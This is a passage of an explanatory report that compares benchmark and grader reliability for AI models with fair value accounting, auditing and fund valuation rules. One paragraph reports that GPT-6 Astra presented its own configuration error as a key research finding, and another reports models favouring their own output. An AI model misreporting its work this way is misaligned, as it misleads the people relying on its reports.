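Squeezing marks toward the middle doesn't by itself change their order. But repeated gradings of the same essay had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 marks, which can easily hide a 1-mark difference between a weak essay and an excellent one. Kay and colleagues think the models may broadly recognize better and weaker essays, but given these figures, a single score would be a poor guide to which of two essays the academic had preferred.

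Noise in the human marks probably explains part of why ChatGPT's marks were less spread out. Kay and colleagues chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, and an essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker. A second academic would probably have given it a lower mark, as ChatGPT did. This noise also makes human marks vary more than the quality of the essays does. Kay and colleagues suggest that a consensus mark from several people would be a better comparison.

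### Plots

The models did much better on 1,400 plots that students and AI models had made for a laboratory course at Durham. Three models' marks had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with human marks. Yeadon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the work best, but its totals were off by an average of 6.6 marks out of 70. Gemini 3 Pro ranked the work slightly less well, at 0.88, but its totals were off by only 4.2 marks, within the range of disagreement between human markers. A developer who needs accurate marks more than an accurate ranking would therefore do better with Gemini 3 Pro.

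Human markers gave the AI-made submissions an average of 41 out of 70 and the students' submissions an average of 64, so a grader that could only tell the two groups apart would get much of the ranking right. The models also saw the code and notes leading up to each plot in a form that the human markers didn't have.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

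The models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so a level of 65 percent doesn't mean that they can do 65 percent of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee would have to notice that mistake before the rest of the work was useful.

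The 65 percent average also leaves out some work that models can already do. Epoch removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The index did not reflect this large difference between the two models on this kind of work, though the tasks come from only one employer.

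Models also preferred their own output to human work that people had separately judged to be better. A developer who asked those models to choose between the two would have ended up with the worse version.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to fix each problem, and automated tests determine whether it passes. In practice, a change also has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge it into the code.

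METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, and METR used that rate as the standard for good work. It divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

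On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points lower than the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

The test score is therefore higher than the share of problems that a model can solve to a maintainer's satisfaction. METR gave the models only one attempt, and the gap might shrink if they could revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do.

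The evidence about ranking is weaker. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models, so tests that ignore quality may have ranked it too high. Maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

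METR calls maintainer review the "market test" for code, and it is about as close as an AI output gets to an exit price. That price is still uncertain. Maintainers had already accepted all 47 of the human-written changes once, but turned down almost a third of them on a second review.

### When the outside check is wrong

Tests can also fail correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. Most often, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so working solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't part of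 the task.

At least 16 percent of the benchmark's problems are faulty, counting only those the audit found. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent.

These tests distort the ranking of models as well as their scores, because some models had seen the answers. A test that every model fails wouldn't change the ranking, but a model that has seen the required function name can pass where a model that writes better code fails. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or solutions from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible.

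OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that top score must come from broken tasks.

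Physics benchmarks have similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six of them, in which faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63 percent of the error cases examined. On two benchmarks, grader mistakes were more common. In many cases, the model's solution was right and the reference solution was wrong. The scores were therefore substantially too low.

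Wrong reference solutions lower the scores of strong models most, since a weak model would have failed many of those problems anyway. This narrows the measured gap between models and can hide it near the top of the scale. Even a corrected score covers only problems with a known answer. In the researchers' tests, AI agents made considerably less progress on open problems in theoretical physics than on those in mathematics.

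### Disputing an outside check

A faulty test is a little like a price from a distressed sale, which a bank may disregard when it values its assets. A developer can have good reasons to reject the test, but it also has an interest in rejecting it. AIG was in the same position when it objected to Goldman's valuations.

The errors an audit finds depend on which results it covers. OpenAI first audited problems that its model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. METR mostly examined changes that had passed, and found that the tests were too lenient. A developer that examines only its model's failures will revise its scores upward, just as a bank that disputes only low prices will end up with high values. Checking a random sample of both passes and failures would avoid this.

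METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those problems. This is consistent with the finding that many tests were faulty, because a change can fail a badly designed test and also be wrong. But it suggests that repairing strict tests may raise scores by less than the number of faulty problems implies, although the sample was small and came from only three projects.

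When a test question has a correct answer, AI developers can check a disputed score more easily than banks can check a disputed valuation. Experts can rework a physics problem, correct the reference solution and regrade every model. Nobody can repeat Merrill's sale to find out what price the assets would have fetched if the seller hadn't needed capital and the buyer had paid in cash.

A developer who doubts one person's mark for an essay can only ask more people to mark it. If markers agreed as little as those at Durham, two panels would each need about 70 markers for their average marks to correlate at 0.8.

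## What accounting standard setters changed

Between 2006 and 2011, FASB and the IASB, the US and international standard setters, set out when a bank may dismiss a low price as the result of a distressed sale. They also required banks to tell investors more about the assumptions behind Level 3 values.

### A single definition

In 2006, FASB issued *Fair Value Measurements* (FAS 157), which gave US companies one definition of fair value, the price in an orderly sale, and one ranking of the inputs used to measure it. Companies already reported some assets at fair value, but the guidance was scattered across many standards that defined the term differently. FAS 157 did not require companies to report any additional assets at fair value.

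A company now had to identify the market where it would normally sell an asset and use the price there, even if another market offered more. If there was no price, it could compare the asset with similar ones or discount the future payments, using observable inputs as far as possible. If two methods gave different results, it had to pick the most representative point in the range. It could switch methods if the new one was at least as representative, and it needed to discuss the change only in its annual accounts.

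FAS 157 took effect for financial years that began after November 15, 2007, when CDOs were already hard to sell. Companies and auditors struggled to tell which sales were forced. According to FASB's *Determining Fair Value When the Volume and Level of Activity* (2009), some complained that the last available price was getting too much weight, even when it needed a large adjustment.

### Guidance for inactive markets

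The SEC and FASB issued a joint clarification on September 30, 2008, and FASB issued formal guidance on October 10, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009). The guidance included a worked example about a CDO tranche that had almost stopped trading. When the market was last active, the tranche's price implied an annual return of 15 percent. The holder estimated that buyers now wanted 1 percentage point more for default risk and 4 more because the tranche was hard to sell, for a total of 20 percent. Quotes from two brokers implied 23 and 27 percent.

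The holder settled on a discount rate of 22 percent. It gave its own estimate more weight because the brokers' quotes were not binding offers and came from the brokers' own models, while the holder could check some of its own inputs against market data. That reason is sensible, but the choice also favors the holder, because a lower rate means a higher value. If the tranche promised a single payment of $100 in five years, it would be worth $37 at 22 percent, but $33 at the two quotes' average of 25 percent.

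The IASB convened a panel of valuation experts, which published its own advice on inactive markets that same month. The European Commission pressed the IASB to go further and let banks reclassify some financial instruments, which could take them out of fair value accounting. The IASB changed the rule on October 13, after only ten days, according to the Risk.net article *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value*.

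### The SEC declines to suspend fair value

Some American banks and politicians wanted to suspend FAS 157. In October 2008, Congress gave the SEC 90 days to study the question. On December 30, the SEC's staff delivered a report advising against suspension. According to the SEC's *Congressionally-Mandated Study Says Improve, Do Not Suspend, Fair Value Accounting Standards* (2008), the staff found that fair value had played no meaningful role in that year's bank failures. They blamed growing credit losses, doubts about the quality of bank assets and, in some cases, a loss of confidence among lenders and investors.

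The financial institutions in the study reported 45 percent of their assets at fair value, and changes in value affected income for only 25 percent of assets. Gibson Dunn also explains that suspending FAS 157 would have achieved little because other standards required fair value. Companies would still have had to report it, but without a common definition and with older, sometimes conflicting guidance.

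Posner's *SEC staff issues report to Congress on fair value accounting* lists the staff's eight recommendations. The staff wanted to keep FAS 157 and the existing fair value requirements but improve how companies applied them, especially at Levels 2 and 3, through better disclosure and more guidance on inactive markets and forced sales. The other recommendations were to revise the rules for writing down impaired assets, support sound judgment by preparers, keep investors' needs first, monitor how standards worked in practice, and simplify the accounting for investments.

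### April 2009

Politicians used the recommendations to press for faster change. On March 11, 2009, two Republican congressmen wrote to the SEC urging it to act on its own study, according to the House document *Mark to Market Timeline of Events*. FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, testified before a congressional subcommittee the next day. According to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009), he accepted that honest reporting can make a downturn worse, but said that countering such effects was "not the role of accounting standard setters". The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would act if the standard setters did not.

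FASB proposed new guidance four days later and approved it on April 2. Under the first draft, banks would have presumed that sales were distressed unless they could show otherwise. Analysts estimated that this could have inflated balance sheets by as much as 20 percent, according to *Concerns over political influence*. FASB dropped the presumption from the final version, which all five board members supported.

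Under that version, a bank must first decide whether trading in an asset has fallen significantly. Signs include few recent trades, outdated quotes, large differences between dealers and a wide gap between buying and selling prices. If trading has fallen, the bank must examine the available prices more closely and may have to adjust them.

The bank then has to judge whether each sale was orderly. It may not have been if the seller had too little time to market the asset, approached only one buyer, was close to bankruptcy, had a legal or regulatory obligation to sell, or got a price far out of line with other recent sales. The bank's conclusion determines how much the price counts:

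| What the bank concludes about the sale | Weight it gives the price |
| --- | --- |
| It was not orderly | Little, if any |
| It was orderly | Depends on how large, recent and comparable the sale was |
| There is too little information to tell | Some, but less than for a sale known to be orderly |

Under the rule in the last row, a bank can't ignore a low price just because it knows little about the sale. It also can't treat every sale in a weak market as distressed, and its own plan to hold an asset still doesn't affect the valuation. If the bank took part in a sale, FASB expects it to know whether the sale was orderly.

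Merrill Lynch's sale to Lone Star at 22 cents on the dollar came before these rules, but it shows how they work. Under them, Merrill would have had to decide whether its sale was orderly. Another bank with similar tranches might not have known enough to decide that, but it would still have had to consider the price and any differences between its tranches and Merrill's.

The guidance also gives a dealer's binding offer more weight than an indicative quote, and a quote based on actual trades more weight than one based on a model. Under this rule, Merrill's estimates in the dispute between AIG and Goldman Sachs would have carried little weight, because they were not actual bids or offers.

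### What banks must disclose

FAS 157 had required banks from the start to explain how their Level 3 balance changed over the period, in a table called a roll-forward. This invented example is for a bank's senior CDO tranches:

| Change during the year | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Balance on January 1 | 400 |
| Purchases | +50 |
| Sales | −30 |
| Principal repaid | −20 |
| Losses | −60 |
| Transfers into Level 3 | +150 |
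| Transfers out of Level 3 | −10 |
| Balance on December 31 | 480 |

The balance rose by $80 million, although the bank lost $60 million on these tranches. Most of the increase came from tranches that the bank used to value with market data and now values with its own assumptions. The bank must also report how much of the loss relates to assets it still holds. If that portion is $45 million, the bank has not yet tested three-quarters of the loss through a sale.

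Under the original rule, the bank could have reported transfers in and out as a single net figure. If it had moved $150 million of tranches in and $150 million of other assets out, that figure would have been zero. A 2010 update required separate figures and the reasons for significant transfers, as the accounting firm Marcum (2010) explains.

The roll-forward says nothing about the assumptions themselves. In May 2011, the IASB issued IFRS 13, and FASB issued a matching update of the US rules. Companies now had to describe how they arrived at Level 3 values, give figures for the unobservable inputs, and explain how sensitive the values were to them. JPMorganChase's range of 27 to 79 percent for credit correlation is a disclosure of this kind. The invented bank might report the following:

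| Unobservable input | Range used | If the input were | Value would change by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a bond lost in a default | 40–70% | 10 points higher | −$25 million |
| Default correlation | 20–50% | 10 points higher | −$12 million |
| Discount rate | 10–16% | 1 point higher | −$15 million |

An investor who thinks the bank has assumed too low a correlation can now estimate what a higher one would cost. AIG's investors could not do this in December 2007 for the $3.6 billion adjustment behind its loss estimate, because they didn't know about it. But a table that changes one input at a time can make a value look safer than it is. In a housing slump, losses, correlation and discount rates would probably rise together, and the bank in the example could lose more than $50 million.

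### Matching the model to the purchase price

The 2011 rules also require a company to calibrate its model if it buys an asset at fair value and will later use unobservable inputs to value it. The model must give the purchase price on the day of purchase. A bank that pays $80 for a tranche therefore can't use its own model to value it at $85 that evening and record a $5 gain. FAS 157 had cancelled earlier guidance under which companies initially valued some derivatives at the transaction price.

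The requirement applies only if the purchase price was a fair value. FAS 157 lists several reasons it might not be, such as a deal between related companies, a payment that also covered something else, or a seller under duress, like the fund that had to sell its bond for $80.

Calibration works best when only one input is in doubt. In the earlier example of ten bonds, the senior tranche was worth $69.85 if defaults were independent and $68.87 if the housing market linked them. A bank that paid $68.87 but whose model assumed independent defaults would have to change the model. It could add the link to the housing market, or it could keep the defaults independent and raise each bond's chance of default from 10 to about 18 percent, which gives almost the same value.

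Both versions match the purchase price, but if a housing slump became certain, the version with the link would cut the tranche's value to $64.40. The other version doesn't include the housing market, so its valuation would stay the same until someone changed the default rate. Marked examples had a similarly limited effect on the LLM judges of physics essays. They corrected most of the error in the judges' average mark but didn't correct how the judges ranked the essays.

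The purchase price also becomes less informative over time. In the example FASB published in April 2009, a holder values a mortgage security 15 months after buying it. The holder starts with a risk-free rate of 3 percent and adds 2.5 percentage points for the extra return implied by the purchase price. It then adds 7 points because a mortgage index has fallen since the purchase, and subtracts 0.5 for differences between the security and the index. The resulting rate is 12 percent, and most of it comes from the index.

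Even the half-point is less certain than it looks, because it is the difference between two much larger adjustments. The holder subtracted 3.5 points because its security had previously yielded less than the index, and added 3 points because the security was harder to sell. The 3 points were its best estimate from trades in similar securities. Brokers' quotes implied a rate of 15 to 17 percent, but the holder chose 13 percent, again giving more weight to its own figure. It also disclosed the rate and the effect of using other rates, which FASB's rules did not yet require.

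Calibration can't correct a purchase price that was too high. A model calibrated to boom-time prices would have reproduced the errors in the ratings that buyers relied on.

### Better information or relief for banks

Bankers and investors disagreed about the April 2009 guidance from the day FASB approved it. The American Bankers Association expected it to produce more accurate values, while investor groups feared that banks would be too optimistic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FASB relaxes accounting rules for banks on assets*. One analyst said the change would certainly raise banks' capital. But Citigroup expected no effect on its accounts, and Bank of America's chief executive spoke of an effect of pennies per share.

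Citigroup's answer is plausible because many banks were already using models to value their mortgage securities by late 2007, as Laux and Leuz found. The guidance could still have helped banks whose auditors insisted on the last transaction price. An accounting specialist at Moody's thought auditors had commonly done this and that the new rules gave them a better basis for judging which prices to adjust or ignore.

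Robert Bowen and Urooj Khan found that bank shares generally rose on news that the rules might be relaxed, according to a Columbia Business School summary of their research. They studied events between September 2008 and April 2009, and the effect varied with the type of bank. Shareholders could gain either from more accurate accounts or from rules that let a weak bank avoid raising capital, so the rise in share prices doesn't settle the dispute.

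*Panacea, Pandora's Box, or Placebo* (2011) examined whether falling prices had led banks to sell. At banks with many mortgage securities, more bad loans and less capital, holdings tended to fall when prices fell. The link weakened after April 2009, as the fire-sale argument predicts, which suggests that the guidance gave some banks useful relief. But markets also began to recover that spring, which would have reduced the pressure to sell under any rules.

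### Whether investors believe Level 3 values

Share prices also show how far investors trust the reported values. *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms* (Song, Thomas and Yi, 2010) compared banks' share prices with their reported assets in the first three quarters of 2008. An extra dollar of Level 1 or Level 2 assets added about 97 cents to a bank's market value, while a dollar of Level 3 assets added 68 cents. Investors also counted a dollar of Level 3 liabilities as more than a dollar, as if they suspected banks of understating these debts.

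The discount depended heavily on corporate governance, meaning how well a company's managers are supervised. A dollar of Level 3 assets added 82 cents at well-governed banks but 6 cents at poorly governed ones, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 6-cent estimate is imprecise, and poorly governed banks may have had other problems, so investors probably didn't think these assets were almost worthless. But governance made much less difference at Levels 1 and 2, where managers have less influence over the valuation.

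Goh, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*, extended the comparison to 2011. The table shows how much a dollar of each kind of asset added to a bank's market value:

| Year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.79 |
| 2009 | $1.07 | $0.96 | $0.85 |
| 2010 | $1.04 | $1.00 | $0.88 |
| 2011 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.88 |

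Level 3 assets added 17 cents less than Level 1 assets in 2008 and 22 cents less in 2009, so there is no sign here that the April 2009 guidance quickly made investors more confident. By 2011, the gap had narrowed to 12 cents, and the difference between Level 3 and the other levels was no longer statistically significant. The 2011 disclosure rules can't explain this improvement because they took effect only in 2012. Calmer markets are a more likely cause, perhaps helped by the 2010 update.

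Investors may have discounted Level 3 values because they expected honest mistakes or suspected inflation. Goh and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, because investors did not apply a larger discount to banks that reported large Level 3 gains, where they might have suspected manipulation. This evidence is indirect, since investors may have failed to spot inflated gains.

### Whether disclosure made the values better

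*Level 3 Fair Value Measurement and Systemic Risk* (Liao, Ott and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the 2011 rules changed the values themselves, using data on 263 US bank holding companies from 2010 to 2013. Before the new disclosures, banks with more Level 3 assets went on to report more write-downs of their securities, which suggests they had been putting off losses. The link weakened significantly once banks had to disclose their inputs.

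A stronger economy could have had the same effect, so the researchers compared Level 3 assets with Level 2 assets, whose disclosures the new rules did not change. The link between assets and later write-downs weakened more at Level 3. The two kinds of assets differ, but the result also held for asset-backed securities alone, which banks value in much the same way at both levels.

The April 2009 guidance was already in force when banks put off recognizing losses in 2010 and 2011. This pattern suggests that some banks used their freedom in Level 3 valuations to delay bad news, although the study can't show whether the guidance encouraged this.

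The improvement was concentrated among banks that gave clear figures for their inputs, with little change at banks that met the new rules with vague descriptions. This fits the idea that disclosure works by letting outsiders check the assumptions. But the banks chose how clear to be, and those that published clear figures may already have been taking more care over their valuations.

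## How auditors and regulators test Level 3 values

An auditor is an accounting firm that a company pays to examine its accounts. It can inspect a bank's valuation model and ask to see the sales the bank left out, whereas investors have to rely on the bank's disclosures to question its assumptions. But like investors, the auditor has no market price to use when it decides whether a Level 3 value is reasonable.

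### Three ways to audit an estimate

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. In December 2018, it replaced three older standards on estimates with a single one, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2018). The new standard, *AS 2501*, lets an auditor test the company's own process, form an independent estimate, use evidence from after the date of the accounts, or combine these approaches.

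An auditor who tests the process checks the company's method, data and significant assumptions. An assumption is usually significant if a small change in it moves the value a lot, if managers could easily bias it, or if it is unobservable. The default correlation of a CDO can meet all three conditions. The auditor must also check that the assumptions make sense together and fit the company's other estimates. This can catch a bank that assumes falling house prices for its mortgage loans but rising ones for its CDOs. Testing the process can also catch bad data or an unjustified change of method. But if the auditor and the bank both find a correlation of 20 percent reasonable, testing the process won't reveal that the correlation should have been 60 percent.

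An independent estimate can catch that kind of mistake if the auditor's assumptions really are independent. The estimate is often a range. Suppose an auditor thinks a tranche is worth $60 to $70 and the bank has recorded $78. The auditor treats the $8 above the range as a misstatement. If the bank had recorded $70, there would be no misstatement, so an auditor with a wide range will accept many different values. In November 2007, two dealers valued one of AIG's CDOs, Duke Funding, at $70 and $85, while AIG's model gave $99.81. If an auditor had used the dealers' values as the range, AIG's figure would have been almost $15 too high, but the auditor would first have needed evidence that those values were reliable.

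The third approach uses later events, such as a sale. Merrill Lynch valued its tranches at 36 cents on the dollar at the end of June 2008 and agreed to sell them for 22 cents four weeks later. Such a sale can expose a mistake that the bank, its auditor and the rating agencies all share. But it is relevant only as far as it reflects conditions on the date of the accounts, so an auditor would have had to ask how much the market had fallen in those four weeks and how Merrill's loan to the buyer affected the price. Auditors also usually finish within a few months, long before most tranches pay out.

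### Looking for bias

The PCAOB's staff issued an alert about fair value on December 10, 2007, five days after AIG gave investors its $1.5 billion loss estimate. The alert, which added no rules, reminded auditors that they already had to understand how a company had reached a value and question the assumptions, even when the value came from an outside pricing service.

The international standard, ISA 540 (Revised), dates from 2018 and offers much the same three approaches. It also requires auditors to design tests that don't favor evidence supporting management or leave out evidence contradicting it. Before finishing, auditors must weigh all the evidence, for and against. They must also review how earlier estimates turned out, mainly to see whether management tends to err in one direction.

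Skepticism is difficult because auditors normally see management's number before they form their own. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), one of a series of staff reminders, warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An auditor who starts from $78 may look for reasons to accept it, and there are usually some for a Level 3 asset.

Bias can also be impossible to detect from any single value. Suppose a bank holds ten tranches, the auditor's range for each is $4 million wide, and the bank has recorded every tranche at the top of its range. None of the ten values is a misstatement, but their total is $20 million above the total of the midpoints. AS 2501 therefore requires auditors to evaluate bias across estimates as well as in each one.

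If the ten errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all ten values falling in the upper half of the range would be about 1 in 1,000. But one honest mistake about house prices could raise the values of all ten tranches. The pattern is a good reason to look for a shared assumption, but weaker evidence that anyone meant to inflate the values.

### What the auditor found at AIG

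The 2010 summary of AIG's statements describes a meeting between AIG executives and the company's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), on November 29, 2007, six days before AIG presented its loss estimate to investors. According to PwC's notes, Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG's trading unit, said AIG needed to quantify the gap between swap and bond values, which could be as much as 10 percent. This gap became the $3.6 billion "negative basis" adjustment.

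After the call, AIG's internal auditor told Cassano that PwC had repeated its positive comments about how he was developing the valuation process. On December 5, the day of the presentation, Cassano received a list of PwC's questions and planned procedures, which included evaluating whether the gap existed. PwC had therefore heard about the adjustment and planned to test it, but investors got the $1.5 billion estimate before the test was finished.

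In February 2008, PwC concluded that AIG had a material weakness in its controls over these valuations, meaning there was a reasonable chance that a large error in the accounts would go uncaught. AIG dropped the adjustment and reported an $11.1 billion loss on the swaps, which led to a net loss of $5.3 billion for the fourth quarter.

The adjustment explains $3.6 billion of the roughly $9.5 billion increase since the December estimate. The rest presumably came from another month of falling prices and further work on the data. PwC could find the weakness without knowing the right value because it could see that AIG had no reliable basis for a large adjustment and poor oversight of the people making it.

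Cassano had assured investors in December that every deal passed a "double review check" by two teams. The second team he described approved the deals, which is different from checking their value a year or two later.

### Checks inside a bank

Traders usually supply the first value for a bank's assets because they know the market best. They may also earn a bonus on the result, so banks have a separate group check the values, a process called independent price verification. EU rules require banks to do it at least monthly, using staff who don't benefit from the trading.

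The staff collect recent trades, dealers' quotes and other outside prices, then compare them with the traders' values. If the difference is larger than a set tolerance, the trader has to justify the value or change it. With a tolerance of $2, a trader could value every bond $1.90 too high and pass each check, so the staff also need to add up the differences. For a Level 3 asset, they often have to check the inputs instead of the price. If they find outside evidence for the discount rate but none for the default correlation, they can do little more than make sure nobody changes the correlation without a good reason.

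Staff who don't trade can still come under pressure from those who do, as the controllers at UBS did.

Backtesting compares earlier values with what the bank or fund later received. Suppose a fund holds 100 loans, and ten of them end during the year. The fund had valued eight of these at $98 each, and the borrowers repay them in full at $100. It had valued the other two at $80 each, but the borrowers run into trouble and it sells the loans for $60 each. The fund's values were only $2.40 too high on average, but it valued its sound loans slightly too low and its troubled loans far too high. It may have made the same errors on the other 90 loans, some of which may also be in trouble.

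However, the ten loans are not a random sample. Healthy borrowers can repay early by borrowing elsewhere, and a fund may delay selling a loan at a large loss. A full repayment is also weak evidence of fair value, because it shows what the borrower paid, not what a buyer would have offered six months earlier.

A backtest's result also depends on which earlier value is compared with the sale price. If a manager is negotiating to sell a loan at $85 and cuts its value from $95 to $86 the week before the sale, a backtest using the last value will show an error of $1. Using the value from three months earlier would show an error of $10, though bad news in between could explain some of that.

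### A deduction for uncertainty

These checks test whether a value is reasonable, but more than one value can be reasonable for the same asset. The EU's prudent valuation rule makes banks hold capital against this uncertainty. For each asset at fair value, the bank estimates a lower price at which it is 90 percent confident it could exit the position. It then deducts the difference between fair value and that price from the capital that counts toward its regulatory requirement.

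Suppose a bank reports a tranche at $70, and its uncertainty about the sale price follows a bell curve centered on $70 with a standard deviation of $6. The prudent price, which the bank can be 90 percent confident of getting or exceeding, is 1.28 standard deviations lower, or about $62.30. The accounts still show $70, but the bank deducts the $7.70 difference from its capital. If it reports $75 on the same evidence, the prudent price stays at $62.30 and the deduction grows to $12.70, so in this simple version the higher valuation adds nothing to its capital.

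The full rule is less strict. For the main kinds of uncertainty, it allows banks to reduce the total by up to about half, because errors on different assets should partly cancel out. Banks with less than €15 billion of assets and liabilities at fair value can instead deduct 0.1 percent of their combined value. Errors could plausibly cancel out across a varied set of bonds, but this is much less plausible for subprime CDOs that all depend on the same assumption about house prices. A bank that had trusted AAA ratings in 2006 might also have put the 90 percent point just below face value.

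### When several prices have one source

All of these checks work better with outside prices, many of which come from pricing services that sell daily values for thousands of securities. When a bond hasn't traded, the service may use a dealer's quote or its own model. If a controller gets values of $85, $86 and $85 from three services that all asked the same dealer, the controller has only one check, and that dealer may have sold the bank the bond.

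Some services collect the banks' own valuations and send back the average. A bank can use this to see when its value is unusual but, as with the consensus among insurers, the comparison can't expose a mistake that all the banks share.

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who has prices from several pricing services can ask fewer questions about how each one works, but only if the security or a very similar one has traded recently, several services routinely price it, their prices are reasonably consistent, and the inputs are generally observable. Level 3 assets fail at least the last condition, so the auditor has to examine the method and inputs behind a representative price, even if the services agree closely.

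An auditor assessing a dealer's quote considers whether the dealer trades that kind of security, whether the quote is binding and up to date, and whether the company can influence the dealer. Each of these questions would have been useful in the dispute between AIG and Goldman Sachs. But they don't fully establish independence, because an unrelated dealer may still use the same model as everyone else.

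### Rule 2a-5 for funds

An investment fund needs accurate values more immediately than a bank does. Uyeda (2025) pointed out in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda at the SIFMA’s Private Markets Valuation Roundtable* that registered closed-end funds must regularly calculate their net asset value, even if their holdings are hard to value. Net asset value is what a fund owns minus what it owes, and some funds use it to set the price at which investors buy and sell shares.

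Suppose a fund with one million shares reports a net asset value of $100 million but is worth only $90 million. A new investor pays $10 million for 100,000 shares at $100 each. The fund is now worth $100 million and has 1.1 million shares, so the new stake is worth only about $9.1 million. The existing investors gain the other $0.9 million. If someone instead sells shares back to the fund at $100, the investors who stay bear the loss.

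The SEC adopted Rule 2a-5 in 2020 to govern these valuations. A fund's board is responsible for them but may assign the work to the fund's adviser, the firm that manages its investments. Whoever does the work must manage the risks in the valuations, choose and test methods, apply them consistently, and oversee any pricing services. An adviser that does the work must also report to the board regularly and keep the fund's portfolio managers from determining the values.

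The adviser is usually paid a percentage of the fund's assets, so it earns more when it values them higher. The fund's board is supposed to counter this conflict of interest, but it relies heavily on the adviser for information. According to AIMA's *Summary of SEC roundtable on private markets*, panels at the March 2026 roundtable discussed the board's role, yearly risk assessments, backtesting and independent pricing services.

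### Private credit in 2026

Private credit, meaning loans that funds make directly to companies, is now testing these rules. The loans rarely trade, so most of their values are Level 3. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026), which describes a statement SEC staff issued on September 28, notes that private credit held by registered funds grew from about $170 billion in December 2020 to $270 billion in December 2025. Individual investors are among those exposed. According to law firm figures quoted in Hunter's *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (2026), more than half the assets of interval funds, which buy back shares only at set times, were Level 3 at the end of 2025.

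The statement reminded funds, without creating new duties, that a loan's value has to reflect current credit spreads, how hard the loan is to sell, and the return a buyer would demand. It also stressed the importance of comparing model results with outside evidence, such as similar transactions and signs of what buyers would pay.

The staff singled out payment-in-kind interest, which a borrower pays by adding it to the loan. A company that owes $100 million at 10 percent can skip a year's cash interest and owe $110 million. The fund records $10 million of income without receiving any cash. If the borrower did this because it was short of money, the loan may well be worth less than $110 million.

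Two days later, the SEC proposed letting more funds pay performance fees. As Hunter points out, valuations may then affect advisers' pay even more.

#### A penalty for the process

In February 2026, the SEC settled a case against an adviser that the law firm Shustak Reynolds & Partners identifies as Madison Capital Funding. Between March and May 2020, when COVID-19 was disrupting markets, the adviser sold loans to private funds it managed. It had promised to sell them at fair value. BDO's *SEC Enforcement* explains that the SEC penalized the adviser for failing to determine that value reasonably, not for an error in the values.

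The adviser paid a $900,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It had already reimbursed the funds about $5.0 million plus interest after an SEC examination, according to Mondaq's *SEC enforcement action acts as valuation processes reminder for credit funds*. All but one of the loans later performed fully or were repaid.

That record doesn't show that the prices were fair. If a buyer in April 2020 would have paid only $90 for a loan, a fund that paid $100 overpaid by $10, even if the borrower later repaid every dollar. The case also shows why regulators often challenge the valuation process rather than the price. It is difficult to establish what a loan would have fetched in a market with hardly any buyers, and much easier to show that an adviser kept using an old method after conditions had changed.

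#### Investors' allegations

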